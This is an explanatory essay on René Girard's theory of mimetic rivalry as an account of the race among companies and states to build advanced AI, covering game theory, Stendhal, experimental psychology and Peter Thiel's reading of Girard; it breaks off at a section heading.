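# Mimetic rivalry as an explanation of the race to build advanced AI

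## The AI race and Girard's theory of rivalry

The AI race is the competition to be first to build more capable artificial intelligence. A few companies lead it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the governments of the United States and China have taken an interest in who wins. It is a race, and not just ordinary competition for customers, because each developer sets its pace by what it expects the others to do. Many of the people taking part say that the technology is dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies continued to build it. Developers who have to explain this tend to say that a less careful company or a hostile country would otherwise get there first, and those rivals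 can give the same explanation.

One explanation of the race needs only stakes and incentives. Suppose that whoever first builds very capable AI gains a great deal, including profit, military advantage and a say in how safely it works. Then even a developer who fears the technology may have good reason to hurry, since holding back alone would not reduce the danger and would let someone else gain those advantages. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be vain or confused. Each developer would want these advantages even if it had never heard of the others, and rivals affect only how it plans to get them.

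Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, usually models this predicament as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each be careful or hurry, and we give their results invented scores. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both hurry, each gets 1. If only one hurries, that developer gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each developer scores higher by hurrying whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both hurry and get 1, though both would prefer 3. This result is called an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Avoiding it requires changing the scores or finding a way to check and enforce a promise to be careful.

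The other explanation comes from René Girard (1923–2015), a French literary critic and anthropologist who made his career in the United States. Girard held that people learn what to want by copying one another, and that this copying turns them into rivals. He called this kind of wanting mimetic desire, from the Greek word for imitation. On this view, each developer wants to build advanced AI partly because its competitors do. The investor Peter Thiel, who encountered Girard's work as a student at Stanford, has done more than anyone to bring the idea to Silicon Valley.

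The two explanations are compatible, since a laboratory could face a real prisoner's dilemma and also want the prize more because a rival wants it. But in the example above, the payoffs of 4 and 3 are fixed before anyone chooses. Girard's theory tries to explain where such payoffs come from, and its central claim is that they change as the players watch each other.

### The triangle

Girard came to the subject of rivalry through novels. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *René Girard (1923—2015)*, he trained as a medievalist, emigrated in 1947, and then had to teach courses on European fiction that he barely knew. While preparing the courses, he found one pattern in Cervantes, Stendhal, Flaubert, Dostoevsky and Proust, and he made it the subject of his first book, *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel* (1961).

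Girard describes desire as a triangle of a subject, an object and a mediator, the person whose desire the subject copies. *Triangular Desire in Cervantes, Flaubert and Stendhal*, a set of extracts from his book, begins with Don Quixote, who lets Amadis of Gaul, the hero of his favourite romances, choose his desires for him. The objects change from windmills to a barber's basin to puppets, but the mediator is always Amadis. Don Quixote's squire, Sancho Panza, copies his master in turn and dreams of governing an island. Some of Sancho's desires are not copied, however, and he wants cheese or a skin of wine simply because he sees it. This is an important limit on the theory. Anyone applying it to AI has to ask whether people want the technology mainly for itself, as Sancho wants cheese, or mainly because they have copied someone else's desire, as he did with the island.

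A scene in Stendhal's *The Red and the Black* (1830) illustrates most of the theory. M. de Rênal is mayor of the small town of Verrières, and M. Valenod is the richest and most influential man there after him. Rênal wants to hire Julien Sorel, a peasant's clever son, as tutor to his boys. He does not much care about their education, but he tells his wife that Valenod has no tutor and might steal this one. When Rênal offers Julien's father very favourable terms, the old man lies and replies, "We have a better offer." Rênal is certain that the offer is Valenod's, and his desire to hire Julien doubles. Girard reads the scene as the mayor copying, down to its intensity, a desire that he only imagines Valenod has.

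An economist could object that none of this requires imitation. A buyer who believes he has a competitor may raise his bid without wanting the thing any more than before. The objection is a good one, because the price Rênal offers is compatible with both explanations. We can tell them apart only by imagining that Valenod leaves town. An ordinary buyer would then be pleased to get the tutor for less, while Girard's buyer would start to wonder why he had wanted a tutor. According to an unsigned lecture on Girard at the website Wisdom Portal, desire can depend so much on rivalry that it languishes when the rivalry ends.

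Later in the novel, Julien uses old Sorel's trick to win back the proud Mathilde de la Mole. He courts another woman, whose interest in him revives Mathilde's. Father and son both understand that a person can make someone want something by showing that somebody else wants it, whether or not that is true. So somebody who stands to gain from a rivalry can start one merely by reporting that it exists.

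### Near and distant mediators

Copying another person's desires does not always lead to conflict. Don Quixote will never compete with Amadis, a character in a book, and Julien Sorel, who worships Napoleon and reads his memoirs, will never fight him for an empire. Girard calls this external mediation, in which the mediator, the person whose desires are copied, is too distant to compete with. In internal mediation, the mediator is close enough to become a rival, so the person who taught the admirer to want something also stands in the way of getting it.

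This distance is social. Sancho rides beside Don Quixote every day, but the two never become rivals because they want different kinds of things. The distance can also shrink. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctoral student who copies a supervisor's work and habits and ends up competing with the supervisor for recognition. Girard thought that modern life had brought most people's mediators closer, because once birth no longer fixes rank, anyone can aspire to anything and neighbours become competitors. Alexis de Tocqueville had similarly noticed in the 1830s that even the smallest inequality hurts when conditions are nearly equal.

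Rênal and Valenod live in the same small town and want the same standing in it, which makes their rivalry a very pure case of internal mediation. People proclaim their imitation of a distant mediator but hide their imitation of a near one, from themselves as well as from others. Don Quixote boasts of imitating Amadis and recommends the practice to Sancho, but Rênal would be mortified to hear that he imitates Valenod.

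### The desire returns

At first only Rênal is copying, and the interest he copies is imaginary, but Valenod does eventually call on Julien's father. The lecture at Wisdom Portal explains this change by the order of events. Rênal acts first because he wrongly suspects that Valenod is interested in Julien, and his haste shows Valenod that the young man is worth having. Valenod then copies Rênal, which makes the mayor's suspicion come true and lets him believe he was right from the start.

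Girard calls this double mediation. Each man is now the other's mediator and takes the other's eagerness as proof of the object's value, when that eagerness is only a copy of his own. "Desire circulates between the two rivals more and more quickly," Girard writes, and it grows with every circuit. The lecture compares the pair to two absent-minded professors who follow each other, each believing that the other knows the way.

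The lecture also mentions a mathematical counterpart, Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red and one white ball. A ball is drawn blindly and returned with another of the same colour, and this is repeated. After many draws, the share of red balls settles somewhere between none and all, at a level that depends mostly on the first few draws. By then, the result looks as if it had been fixed from the start. Similarly, two people who copy each other can converge firmly on an object picked out by chance. This is a strong claim about value, and it doesn't apply everywhere. Some things are worth having regardless of who else wants them, and rivals may agree on them simply for that reason.

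### The object fades and the rivals grow alike

A rivalry cannot start without an object, but the object matters less as the rivalry intensifies, because the subject's attention moves to the mediator. Girard argues that the subject wanted the mediator's apparent self-sufficiency all along, and that possessing the object seemed a way to get it. He calls this wish to be the other person metaphysical desire. *The Genius to Glue Them Together*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes his line that "the object is to the mediator what the relic is to a saint", and people value a relic because of its connection to the saint.

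In Stendhal's novel, the quarrel between Rênal and Valenod continues after the tutor drops out of it. As an essay on Girard and American politics in The New Atlantis (2023) recounts, Valenod wins the favour of the ultras, the extreme royalists, and becomes their candidate. Rênal then declares himself a liberal. Royalists and liberals had real differences in 1820s France, but these do not explain the mayor's conversion, and Valenod's politics are a better guide to what Rênal will believe next.

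Girard calls such rivals doubles. They grow alike as they copy each other, while each insists that they are different. In Stendhal's *The Red and the Black*, Rênal is a nobleman who behaves like a businessman, and Valenod is a businessman who would like to be noble. Girard wrote that as the concrete differences between people shrink, "abstract opposition plays an ever larger part". He went further in a 2009 interview with the journalist Cynthia Haven, *Christianity Will Be Victorious, But Only In Defeat*, saying that both sides in an intense conflict come to act and talk the same way because they are growing more hostile.

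Under the theory, Rênal is imitating Valenod both when he wants what Valenod wants and when he adopts the opposite of what Valenod has adopted, which raises the question of what could count as evidence against the theory. The best reply is that the theory is about dependence. An independent Rênal would keep his opinions when Valenod changed his, but the actual Rênal changes whenever Valenod does, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one. This can be checked with a good enough record of who did what and when, but not from the resemblance between two rivals at a single moment.

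### Scapegoats

Compromise over the object will not end a rivalry of this kind if the object has ceased to matter. Girard took up this problem in *Violence and the Sacred* (1972), for which he turned from novels to myths and rituals, and then in *Things Hidden Since the Foundation of the World* (1978). He argued that imitation, which starts the conflict, can also end it. Copying a desire divides people because they cannot all have the object, but copying a hatred can unite them, since any number of people can hate the same person. In a community where everyone is fighting everyone, hostility spreads by imitation until it converges on a single victim, whom the group kills or drives out. Peace follows, and the group concludes that the victim must have caused the trouble.

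This is the scapegoat mechanism, and Girard believed that religion and culture began with it. The victim, held responsible for both the disorder and the peace that followed, becomes a god. Ritual repeats the killing with substitutes, and prohibitions forbid the behaviour that set off the original crisis. Critics reply that nobody can verify such an event in prehistory. Apart from its account of prehistory, the theory makes a psychological claim, that scapegoating works only when people do not know they are doing it. The Wisdom Portal lecture illustrates this with a chief executive who tells her staff that Mr. Hewlett will now be the company's main scapegoat because Mr. Packard is no longer effective in the role. The announcement defeats its purpose because scapegoating requires people to believe that the scapegoat is guilty.

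*The Red and the Black* only partly fits Girard's scapegoat mechanism. Julien shoots and wounds Mme de Rênal, his former lover, and a jury with Valenod as its foreman condemns him to death. He tells the jurors that they mean to punish him for being a peasant who rose above his station. A respectable class uniting against an upstart resembles Girard's crowd. But Julien fired the pistol, so he is hardly an arbitrary victim, and nothing in the novel suggests that his death reconciles the mayor with his rival. Girard worked out the scapegoat mechanism from other materials, a decade after his book on Stendhal, and one can accept his account of rivalry while doubting his account of how it ends.

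### Escalation to extremes

Girard, a Catholic, thought the Gospels had broken the scapegoat mechanism. They tell the familiar story of a crowd and its victim, but from the victim's side, and they declare the victim innocent. People who have absorbed that lesson find it harder to unite against someone in good conscience. Girard considered this a moral advance but found it alarming, because mimetic rivalry continues and the old means of ending it no longer works well.

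His last major book, *Battling to the End* (2007 in French), is about that consequence. It is a reading of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose unfinished treatise *On War* appeared after his death in 1831, and it includes some remarks on China and America. Girard summarised the argument in *On War and Apocalypse*, an essay adapted from the book for First Things. Clausewitz had observed that in war each side dictates the law to the other. If one side uses more force, the other must do the same, and in principle nothing stops this short of the limit. Girard took over Clausewitz's phrase for this, "escalation to extremes", and identified the reciprocal action behind it with mimetic rivalry. He also saw mimetic rivalry in Clausewitz's life, since Clausewitz hated Napoleon as the enemy of Prussia and passionately admired him as a master of war. Clausewitz had to fight the man he admired,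 whereas Julien Sorel could revere Napoleon at no risk to anyone because he knew him only as a dead hero in a book.

Clausewitz wrote that reciprocal action leads to an extreme "in the conception", but he thought that politics and circumstance usually keep actual wars well below it. Girard regarded this qualification as a loss of nerve. The French political thinker Raymond Aron, who wrote a large study of Clausewitz, took it seriously and trusted deterrence to prevent the worst. Eight decades without a nuclear war are some evidence for Aron's view, though Girard was describing a tendency, which may take longer to play out. The New Atlantis essay presents the Cold War arms race as a case of two powers imitating each other beyond all logic, restrained occasionally by treaties. But strategists who have never read Girard also expect two frightened powers to match each other's arsenals, so the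 buildup alone doesn't show whether imitation or fear drove it. Rênal's rising bids for the tutor leave his motive unclear in the same way.

In the First Things essay, Girard recommends that people give up retaliation altogether. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this means being careful whatever the other player does, and a player who does so alone gets 0. Haven raised this difficulty in her interview, saying that it is hard to imagine negotiating in the Middle East without the prospect of war as a last resort. Girard agreed completely and called it "our eternal deadlock". His theory also suggests a less demanding remedy, which Danco describes as distance and differentiation in *Secrets about People*, a blog introduction to Girard for Silicon Valley readers. Rivals who come to occupy different ranks or pursue different things stop being obstacles to one another. Neither remedy works by changing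 payoffs or enforcing a promise, so whether Girard is right about a particular rivalry affects what one does about it.

### Where the theory could be wrong about a race

Applied to a race, Girard's theory makes at least three claims that might turn out to be false. The boldest is that the rival matters more than the prize. If so, a developer's efforts should follow a competitor's moves more closely than they follow news about the technology's value, and the developer should lose interest if the competitor withdrew. A slowdown alone would prove little, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also slow down once the pressure was off, but would still want the prize. Danco adds that fights get uglier as the stakes get smaller, since people who quarrel over nothing have to work harder to justify it. AI is an awkward test of that claim because developers say the stakes are enormous, and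 the explanation from incentives predicts a fierce contest over an enormous prize.

Girard's theory also implies that similarity increases hostility. Relations should then be worst between developers who share a background, a method and an ambition, while a developer with very different values and aims should provoke less hostility. Many people would expect the opposite. But similar companies also compete for the same engineers, customers and investors, which is enough on its own to make them unfriendly. Evidence for Girard's theory would therefore have to show more hostility than this competition explains. It would also have to show that rivals become more alike as the conflict goes on, not just that they were alike at the start.

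Finally, Girard's theory predicts that each side will deny copying the other. Developers publicly cite their rivals as the reason for their haste, but they can admit that a rival forces their pace and still deny that it supplied their goal, which is what Girard's claim concerns. Rênal told his wife openly that Valenod might steal the tutor, but would have denied wanting a tutor because of Valenod. The claim is hard to test by asking developers, because a laboratory that wanted advanced AI for entirely its own reasons would also deny copying, in much the same words. Better evidence would be a record of what the founders said they wanted before the rival appeared, and of how that changed afterwards.

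## Attempts to extend and test the theory, 1979 to today

Girard took his evidence from novels, myths and the Bible. In 1979 two of his readers applied the theory to economics, and since the 2000s psychologists have tested parts of it using experiments and sports results, often without setting out to do so. Their findings mostly concern the early steps of his account, in which people copy another person's desire and become rivals.

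### Scarcity as a social arrangement

The philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Jean-Pierre Dupuy published *L'enfer des choses* ("The Hell of Things"), a book on Girard and economics, in 1979. Dumouchel wrote the part on scarcity and restated its argument in a later paper, *Scarcity, Preferences and Cooperation*. Economists define scarcity as a stock of goods too small to satisfy everyone's needs. People blame scarcity for violence and expect poor neighbourhoods to be dangerous. They also rely on it for order, because need makes people work, and they expect the resulting growth to keep the peace. Economists usually reconcile these views by saying that a severe shortage causes unrest and a milder one causes effort. Dumouchel replies that needs grow along with production, so no particular quantity of goods marks the point where severe scarcity becomes mild, or where scarcity ends.

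Dumouchel therefore looks for the source of scarcity in people's obligations to one another. Anthropologists have described societies whose members must help their kin and neighbours, so that in principle nobody starves unless everybody does. When someone did go hungry, people blamed those who had failed in their duty rather than a lack of food. Dumouchel argues that scarcity became the central problem of modern societies as people gave up these obligations and left one another to manage alone. He insists that people changed their behaviour as well as their thinking, so the resulting want is real.

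Giving up the obligations of mutual help had an advantage, because a man who had to feed his cousin also had to avenge him, which drew him into quarrels that had nothing to do with him. Once those obligations lapsed, quarrels spread less easily, but the losers could no longer count on anyone's help. Dumouchel compares this with Girard's account of the sacred, in which a community also protects itself from its own violence at the expense of victims. The victims of scarcity, however, suffer mainly from other people's indifference rather than at the hands of a crowd, as Girard's do.

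Dumouchel's historical claim is hard to check. Drought also reduces harvests, regardless of what relatives owe each other, and he doesn't deny that goods have real limits. His argument is more persuasive when the amount of the contested good isn't set by nature.

Very capable AI is a case of this kind. Nobody has it yet, so there is no stock that could be too small, and its scarcity depends on what competitors expect the winner to owe the losers. If, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer who hurried alone had to give 2 of its 4 points to the careful one, being careful would score higher whatever the other developer did (3 against 2, or 2 against 1). Neither would then have a reason to hurry, although the prize would be no larger. Somebody would have to enforce the sharing, so Dumouchel's reasoning leads here to a remedy that game theorists would recognise. The remedy would fail if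 the developers mainly wanted to be first, because being first cannot be shared.

Dumouchel also describes many victims of scarcity as collateral damage in other people's conflicts. The rivals bear them no ill will but have no obligation to them. People who take no part in a race to build AI could be in the same position.

### Copying what other people want

Economists mostly ignored this work, and the first experiments on copied goals came from psychology. In *Goal contagion* (2004), Henk Aarts, Peter Gollwitzer and Ran Hassin reported six studies in which participants briefly learned of behaviour that implied a goal and then had a chance to pursue the same goal in a different way. Participants tended to take up the goal, and pursued it more persistently than a passing association of ideas would explain.

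Lebreton, Kawa and colleagues (2012), in *Your goal is mine*, came closer to Girard's triangle of subject, object and mediator. They showed participants short videos of sweets, toys, clothes and tools. The objects came in pairs that differed only in colour. In one video a person whose face was not shown reached for, say, the green sweet, and in the other nobody acted on the sweet. The researchers swapped the colours for half the participants so that a general liking for green could not affect the result. In some of the comparison videos the object moved by itself or a person was present but left it alone, so the researchers could separate the effect of being someone's goal from the effects of movement and a person's presence. After each video, participants rated how desirable the object was.

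According to Scientific American's *You want that?*, the study's 116 participants rated the chosen objects higher. The average difference was 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). Brain scans showed activity in regions that respond to other people's actions and in regions that track how much a person values something. Participants with stronger connections between these regions copied more.

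This result supports the first step in Girard's account, that people want an object more when someone else wants it. The effect is much smaller than in Stendhal's novel, where the mayor's desire to hire a tutor doubles at the thought of a rival employer. But the participants saw only a stranger's hand and had no competitor for the sweet, whereas the mayor knew and envied his rival.

Later researchers have repeated the result several times, usually with small samples. In *Mimetic desire in autism spectrum disorder*, Forgeot d'Arc, Vinckier and colleagues (2016) tested 20 autistic adults and 19 others in Montreal. They used the 60 pairs of objects that had produced the strongest copying in the original study, which should, if anything, have raised the effect. Instead, it was about 0.08 standard deviations in both groups, less than half the earlier figure. Participants who took less pleasure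 in other people's company copied no less than the rest. This finding fits poorly with Girard's view that we copy people because we want to be like them, and suggests a simpler process, at least for trivial objects.

Ticini, Urgesi and Kotz (2017), in *Modulating Mimetic Preference with Theta Burst Stimulation of the Inferior Parietal Cortex*, showed the original videos to 12 volunteers, who rated the chosen objects about half a point higher on a ten-point scale. They then used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region they thought was responsible for this copying, expecting to see less of it. Instead, copying increased for tools and did not change for other objects. The study reproduced the copying effect but cast doubt on the explanation of how the brain produces it.

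A robotic hand may make an object as appealing as a human hand does. Kafkas, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *Grasp and remember*, showed 74 students objects that a human or robotic hand grasped, along with objects that nobody touched. The students rated grasped objects at 48 out of 100 on average and untouched ones at 45.7, with no significant difference between the two kinds of hand. A sample of this size could easily miss a real difference. Still, a robotic hand presumably has no desires for viewers to copy, so if it makes an object more appealing, some of the effect may come from attention to the object. Bry and colleagues (2011), who studied how other people's gaze affects preferences among paintings, suggested another simple explanation, evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like a thing because of what they have seen it paired with.

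The broader research on catching other people's goals gives more reason for caution. Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues (2021), in *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?*, combined 48 results from 4,751 participants, on goals such as helping others, dieting and earning money. They found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small. One correction for journals' preference for positive results lowered the estimate to 0.15, with a margin of error that included zero. Several recent studies with larger samples had found almost no effect. Brohmer and colleagues also expected people to catch common goals more easily than unusual ones, but found no sign that they do.

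These experiments suggest that people sometimes copy desires, and that the average effect is weak when the mediator is a stranger and the object hardly matters. Girard would expect a much stronger effect between people who matter to each other, but the experiments did not test this, because no participant had such a mediator.

### What turns competitors into rivals

Competitors in sport know each other well. In *The Psychology of Rivalry* (2010), Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw defined rivalry as a relationship in which beating one opponent matters more than beating another, even with the same money and reputation at stake. They asked 421 student sportswriters at 73 American universities to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly their basketball team regarded each of the other teams in its league as a rival. They excluded writers who knew too little or disagreed sharply with their colleagues, which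 left 362 at 71 universities. Players and coaches at 11 of the universities gave very similar ratings.

About half of the variation in the ratings came from the relationship between two particular teams. Another quarter reflected how much rivalry a team attracted from all the others, and less than 5 per cent reflected how much rivalry a team felt in general. Oregon State, for example, rated its rivalry with the neighbouring University of Oregon at the maximum of 10, although neither team was unusually prone to rivalry with others. An explanation based only on the prize, or only on the character of each competitor, would leave most of this variation unexplained.

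Rivalry was much stronger between teams whose stadiums were closer together, and being in the same state added 2.4 points even after allowing for distance. Teams were also stronger rivals if they had similar records or academic standing, had met more often, or had more even past results. When Kilduff and colleagues analysed similarity of records and evenness of past results together, only evenness still predicted rivalry. A long history of close games also predicted rivalry better than the last three seasons did.

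These results fit Girard's idea of internal mediation, in which a mediator is close enough to become a rival. They also help answer the objection that similar competitors are hostile only because they want the same resources. All the teams in a conference compete for the same title, so the main prize cannot explain why some pairs are fiercer rivals than others. But neighbouring universities may also compete for the same players and students. The apparent effect of resemblance may also come largely from years of close contests, in which case rivalry would depend more on competitors' history with each other than on how alike they are.

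Most of the rivalries were mutual, but weaker teams often felt more rivalry towards stronger teams than the stronger teams felt towards them. Oregon State gave Arizona a rivalry score of 8 and got 1.75 in return. Girard's account allows for this, since someone can copy and resent a mediator who has barely noticed them. A struggling team could also have ordinary reasons to care most about beating a champion.

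Rivalry seems to affect effort as well. The same researchers found that basketball teams defended harder against rivals, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Gavin Kilduff's research on the impact of rivalry is highlighted*. Kilduff then studied individuals in *Driven to Win* (2014). *The Upside of Rivalry*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an online survey in which he asked 317 people to recall a past competition, half against a rival and half against someone else. Those who recalled a rival reported more motivation and a bigger boost to their performance. This is weak evidence, because people may simply remember the opponents they tried hardest to beat as rivals.

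Kilduff also examined six years of race results for 82 members of an amateur running club, which are more useful because they don't depend on anyone's memory. He identified likely rivals by similar age, the same gender, frequent meetings and close finishes, according to Science News' *To do your best, find a rival*. Runners were about 4.92 seconds per kilometre faster when a likely rival took part, or 25 seconds over five kilometres. Runner's World reported that rivals finished an average of 9 seconds per kilometre apart, so they were not just training partners running side by side. The psychologist Thomas Britt cautioned in Science News that the link does not quite prove that rivals cause the extra speed. For instance, runners in good form might choose the races that their strongest competitors enter.

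People also seem more willing to cheat a rival. *Whatever it takes to win* (LSE Business Review, 2016) reported that Ohio State students were four times as likely to lie to students at the University of Michigan, their university's main rival, as to students at comparable universities. Kilduff and colleagues also give anecdotes from business. British Airways admitted to a "dirty tricks" campaign against Virgin Atlantic, which included telling Virgin's customers that their flights had been cancelled. They also say that Boston Scientific overpaid for the medical company Guidant, largely because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson.

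Rivalry can also lead to cooperation or restraint. In Medical Xpress' *Harnessing a personal rivalry* (2014), Kilduff warned that people may take more risks to beat a rival, but suggested that under the right conditions rivals might cooperate better than other competitors because they share an identity. Companies that compete in many of the same markets sometimes hold back from attacking each other, most likely because each fears retaliation.

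The later steps in Girard's account have no comparable evidence. Kilduff and colleagues measured how alike two teams were, but did not test whether rivalry had made them more alike. None of these experiments showed rivals losing interest in the prize as they became absorbed in each other. The scapegoat mechanism would be even harder to test, because an experimenter would need a group in serious conflict and an arbitrary victim whom the group sincerely believed guilty. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve such an experiment.

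### Copying without mimetic desire

Even when people clearly copy each other, they may do so for reasons other than those Girard proposed, such as thinking that others may know something they don't. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can end up copying one another and ignoring what they themselves know, which economists call herding.

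Suppose one of two technologies, A and B, is better, and people choose between them in turn. Each person has a private hint that is right two times in three, and can see earlier choices but not earlier hints. If the first two people choose A, the third should choose A even with a hint that favours B, since two hints outweigh one. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so they all choose A, and their choices add no information. If the first two disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again. Even though everyone reasons correctly, one herd in five settles on the worse technology.

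Herding can look like mimetic desire, because both can lead a crowd to agree on something for little reason. But herders only want to know which option is better. If they have chosen A and get reliable news that B is better, they should switch to B, and they don't mind other people having A. In Stendhal's novel, the mayor might have been herding if he took a rival's offer as evidence that the young man was a good tutor. He would then have changed his mind on learning that the young man taught badly, no matter who else wanted to hire him.

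*Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion*, by the economists Imas and Madarász (2020), draws on Girard and separates wanting a thing because others want it from learning from others that it is good. The experimenters auctioned a specially made T-shirt to groups of participants, and in some groups they barred a few people, chosen at random, from bidding. When two people in a group of six could not bid, the other four bid nearly 60 per cent more on average than bidders in a group of six where everyone could, and almost twice as much as bidders in a group of four. Standard economics predicts the opposite, that bids fall when there are fewer bidders. Herding cannot explain the result either, because bidders could not learn anything about the shirt's quality from a random exclusion. The effect disappeared when the experimenters excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least.

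Imas and Madarász also ran a version without competition, in which everyone who was allowed to buy could get a shirt. Excluding others at random still raised what people would pay by nearly 50 per cent. If participants had only copied other people's desire, exclusion should have made no difference, because as many people might have wanted the shirt either way. Participants seem to have valued owning something that others wanted and could not get. Imas and Madarász call this mimetic dominance, and trace similar ideas to Rousseau, who described people's wish to feel superior to others two centuries before Girard.

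Their finding is therefore as close to the idea of positional goods as it is to mimetic desire. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced that term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things whose value depends on how one's share compares with other people's, such as a top job or a house with the only good view. People can compete fiercely for that house without copying anyone's desire, because the view is worth having and only one house has it. Being first to build a technology is positional by definition, so a fierce contest for first place isn't enough to show that the competitors learned from each other to want it.

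Companies may also copy each other because they are unsure what to do. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, often without becoming more efficient. They argued that governments and powerful partners impose the same requirements on everyone, and that managers share the same training and professional networks. They also argued that when goals are unclear or nobody understands a technology well, organisations imitate those that seem successful. They called this imitation mimetic, but it involves no envy and needs no rivalry. If they are right, companies should copy each other most when they are most uncertain, whereas Girard expects rivals to grow alike as their hostility increases. Either account fits an industry that is both uncertain and hostile, as new industries often are.

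### Whether anything could refute the theory

Some critics, including the literary scholar Joshua Landy in 2012, think that Girard's theory is too broad to be worth testing. The charge has force, because a Girardian can find a mediator for any desire. If I want what my neighbour wants, I am copying him; if I want the opposite, I am copying him negatively; and if I want something that nobody around me wants, I may have a mediator whom nobody has noticed. Girard himself wrote, in a passage that Dumouchel quotes, that mediators can be imaginary as well as real, and that people often fail to recognise their own.

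Dumouchel offers a partial reply. He treats mimetic theory as a hypothesis about how far our choices depend on other people's, whether we copy them or oppose them. A researcher could measure this dependence and could find that it is low. But Dumouchel also argues that mimetic relations explain the cases where people have steady preferences and behave like the independent agents of economics textbooks. If imitation, opposition and steady independence all support the theory, no observation of how people behave can count against it.

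Girardians can avoid this by saying in advance whose desires will affect whom, and in which direction. Lebreton and colleagues did so when they made a prediction that could have failed, that participants would prefer whichever colour the stranger reached for. A prediction about particular competitors would need to be just as definite, and made before anyone looked at the record. The philosopher Michel Serres called Girard the Darwin of the human sciences. Darwin's theory is also too general for a single observation to refute, but biologists test it through particular hypotheses that sometimes fail. Girard's followers can claim the same standing for his theory only if they also accept some failures.

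In *Who Is René Girard?*, the philosopher Justin E. H. Smith makes a different complaint, that the theory explains too little. Everyone has noticed that people copy each other, he argues, and Thorstein Veblen's work on luxury or Roland Barthes's on fashion explains it at least as well. This is a fair criticism of people who cite Girard whenever two companies sell similar products, but less fair to Girard himself. He made the more unusual claim that copying turns people into rivals and that the rivalry then displaces the object they were competing for, though this has been tested less than the claim that people copy each other.

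Smith also thinks that Girard left out half of what imitation does. Infants move to a drumbeat before they have any idea of social rank, and Baka hunters in Cameroon dance in a line, copying an animal's movements and one another's, with no wish to destroy anybody. The neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese (2009) likewise argued that imitation can produce social bonds and creativity as well as violence. Dumouchel would answer that cooperation and conflict grow together, since we quarrel mostly with the people we work with most closely. That is plausible, but then we cannot tell from copying alone when to expect a fight. An obvious addition to the theory is whether people can share what they have learned to want, as the dancers can but employers who want the same tutor cannot.

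Smith's best objection is that a copied desire can become sincere. A man might buy a Rolex to impress his neighbours, learn how to look after it, and come to love Swiss watchmaking. Smith calls this post-mimetic desire and says Girard's theory had no place for it. It complicates the test of whether someone loses interest when a rival leaves. A founder who started building AI because a competitor was doing so could come to want it for its own sake, and would then carry on after the competitor had gone.

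## Thiel's argument that competition is imitation, 2004 to 2014

Peter Thiel turned Girard's theory into advice, first for statesmen and then for company founders. In the 1990s he belonged to a reading group of about ten people who met Girard every two weeks in a trailer on the Stanford campus. In *From Philosophy to Power*, another member, Paul Leslie, remembers Thiel as intelligent and fully engaged. Robert Hamerton-Kelly, the campus minister who organised the group, saw violence as an almost automatic result of imitation, a grimmer view than Girard's.

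Thiel also had personal reasons to think about rivalry. He had gone from Stanford to its law school and then to a leading Manhattan law firm, which he left after seven months and three days. In *Escape the competition*, an episode of his former colleague Reid Hoffman's podcast Masters of Scale, he said that people who compete hard become very good at what they compete on but often fail to ask whether it is worth doing.

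### An essay on violence and the state

The Society Pages' *Thiel – Girard* describes a July 2004 symposium at Stanford, centred on Girard, about politics after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thiel, who by then ran a hedge fund, gave a paper there and published it in 2007 as *The Straussian Moment*. The paper begins with the fact that Osama bin Laden was rich. Western thinkers from Adam Smith to Marx had treated people as economic actors, and after 1945 Western governments hoped that aid to poor countries would keep the peace. Neither idea explains why the heir to a fortune would start a religious war.

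Thiel turns to Carl Schmitt, a German legal scholar who joined the Nazi party. Laura Bullard reports in *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* that a pacifist Austrian theologian had talked to Thiel about Schmitt's ideas in the 1990s. Schmitt thought that politics is about deciding who the enemy is, and that a country that stops recognising its enemies will still have them. Thiel accepts this but uses Girard to argue against it. If the West fought bin Laden with his own religious ferocity, it might win, but it would give up what made it different from him, and Girard would call the two sides doubles. Schmitt's advice therefore leaves the West with a choice between losing the war and losing its identity.

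Thiel also follows Girard in tracing the origin of states to the scapegoat mechanism. He rejects the account of Hobbes and Rousseau, who imagined people ending a war of all against all by agreeing to a contract, because he finds it absurd that people in the middle of such a fight would sit down and negotiate. He worries that the scapegoat mechanism has stopped working in an age of nuclear weapons.

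Thiel can just about imagine a stable standoff among a handful of nuclear states. But he suspects that other states will want the bomb for prestige, so the number of nuclear states will keep growing. This is the closest the essay comes to a theory of a technological race. As with the Cold War arsenals, fear could explain much of this spread, and prestige is the better explanation only for states that want the bomb but have no nuclear-armed enemy.

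Thiel leaves his main question open. He discusses Leo Strauss, a philosopher who believed that great writers hid dangerous truths between the lines, and suggests that secret coordination among intelligence services, rather than debate at the United Nations, could bring about a worldwide American peace. Yet he ends by advising a Christian statesman to side with peace "in every close case", and adds that no formula can identify one. He doesn't explain how to reconcile secret power with a preference for peace. Thorsten Botz-Bornstein, in *Peter Thiel, The Matrix, and Retrofuturism*, thinks Thiel left the conclusion unresolved on purpose. The European Conservative asks why an essay meant to show Girard's superiority has Strauss in its title.

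Thiel also does not explain how two particular rivals might stop fighting. But he had ended a rivalry of his own four years earlier, and he later made it one of the main examples in his book about business.

### From lost profits to lost judgement

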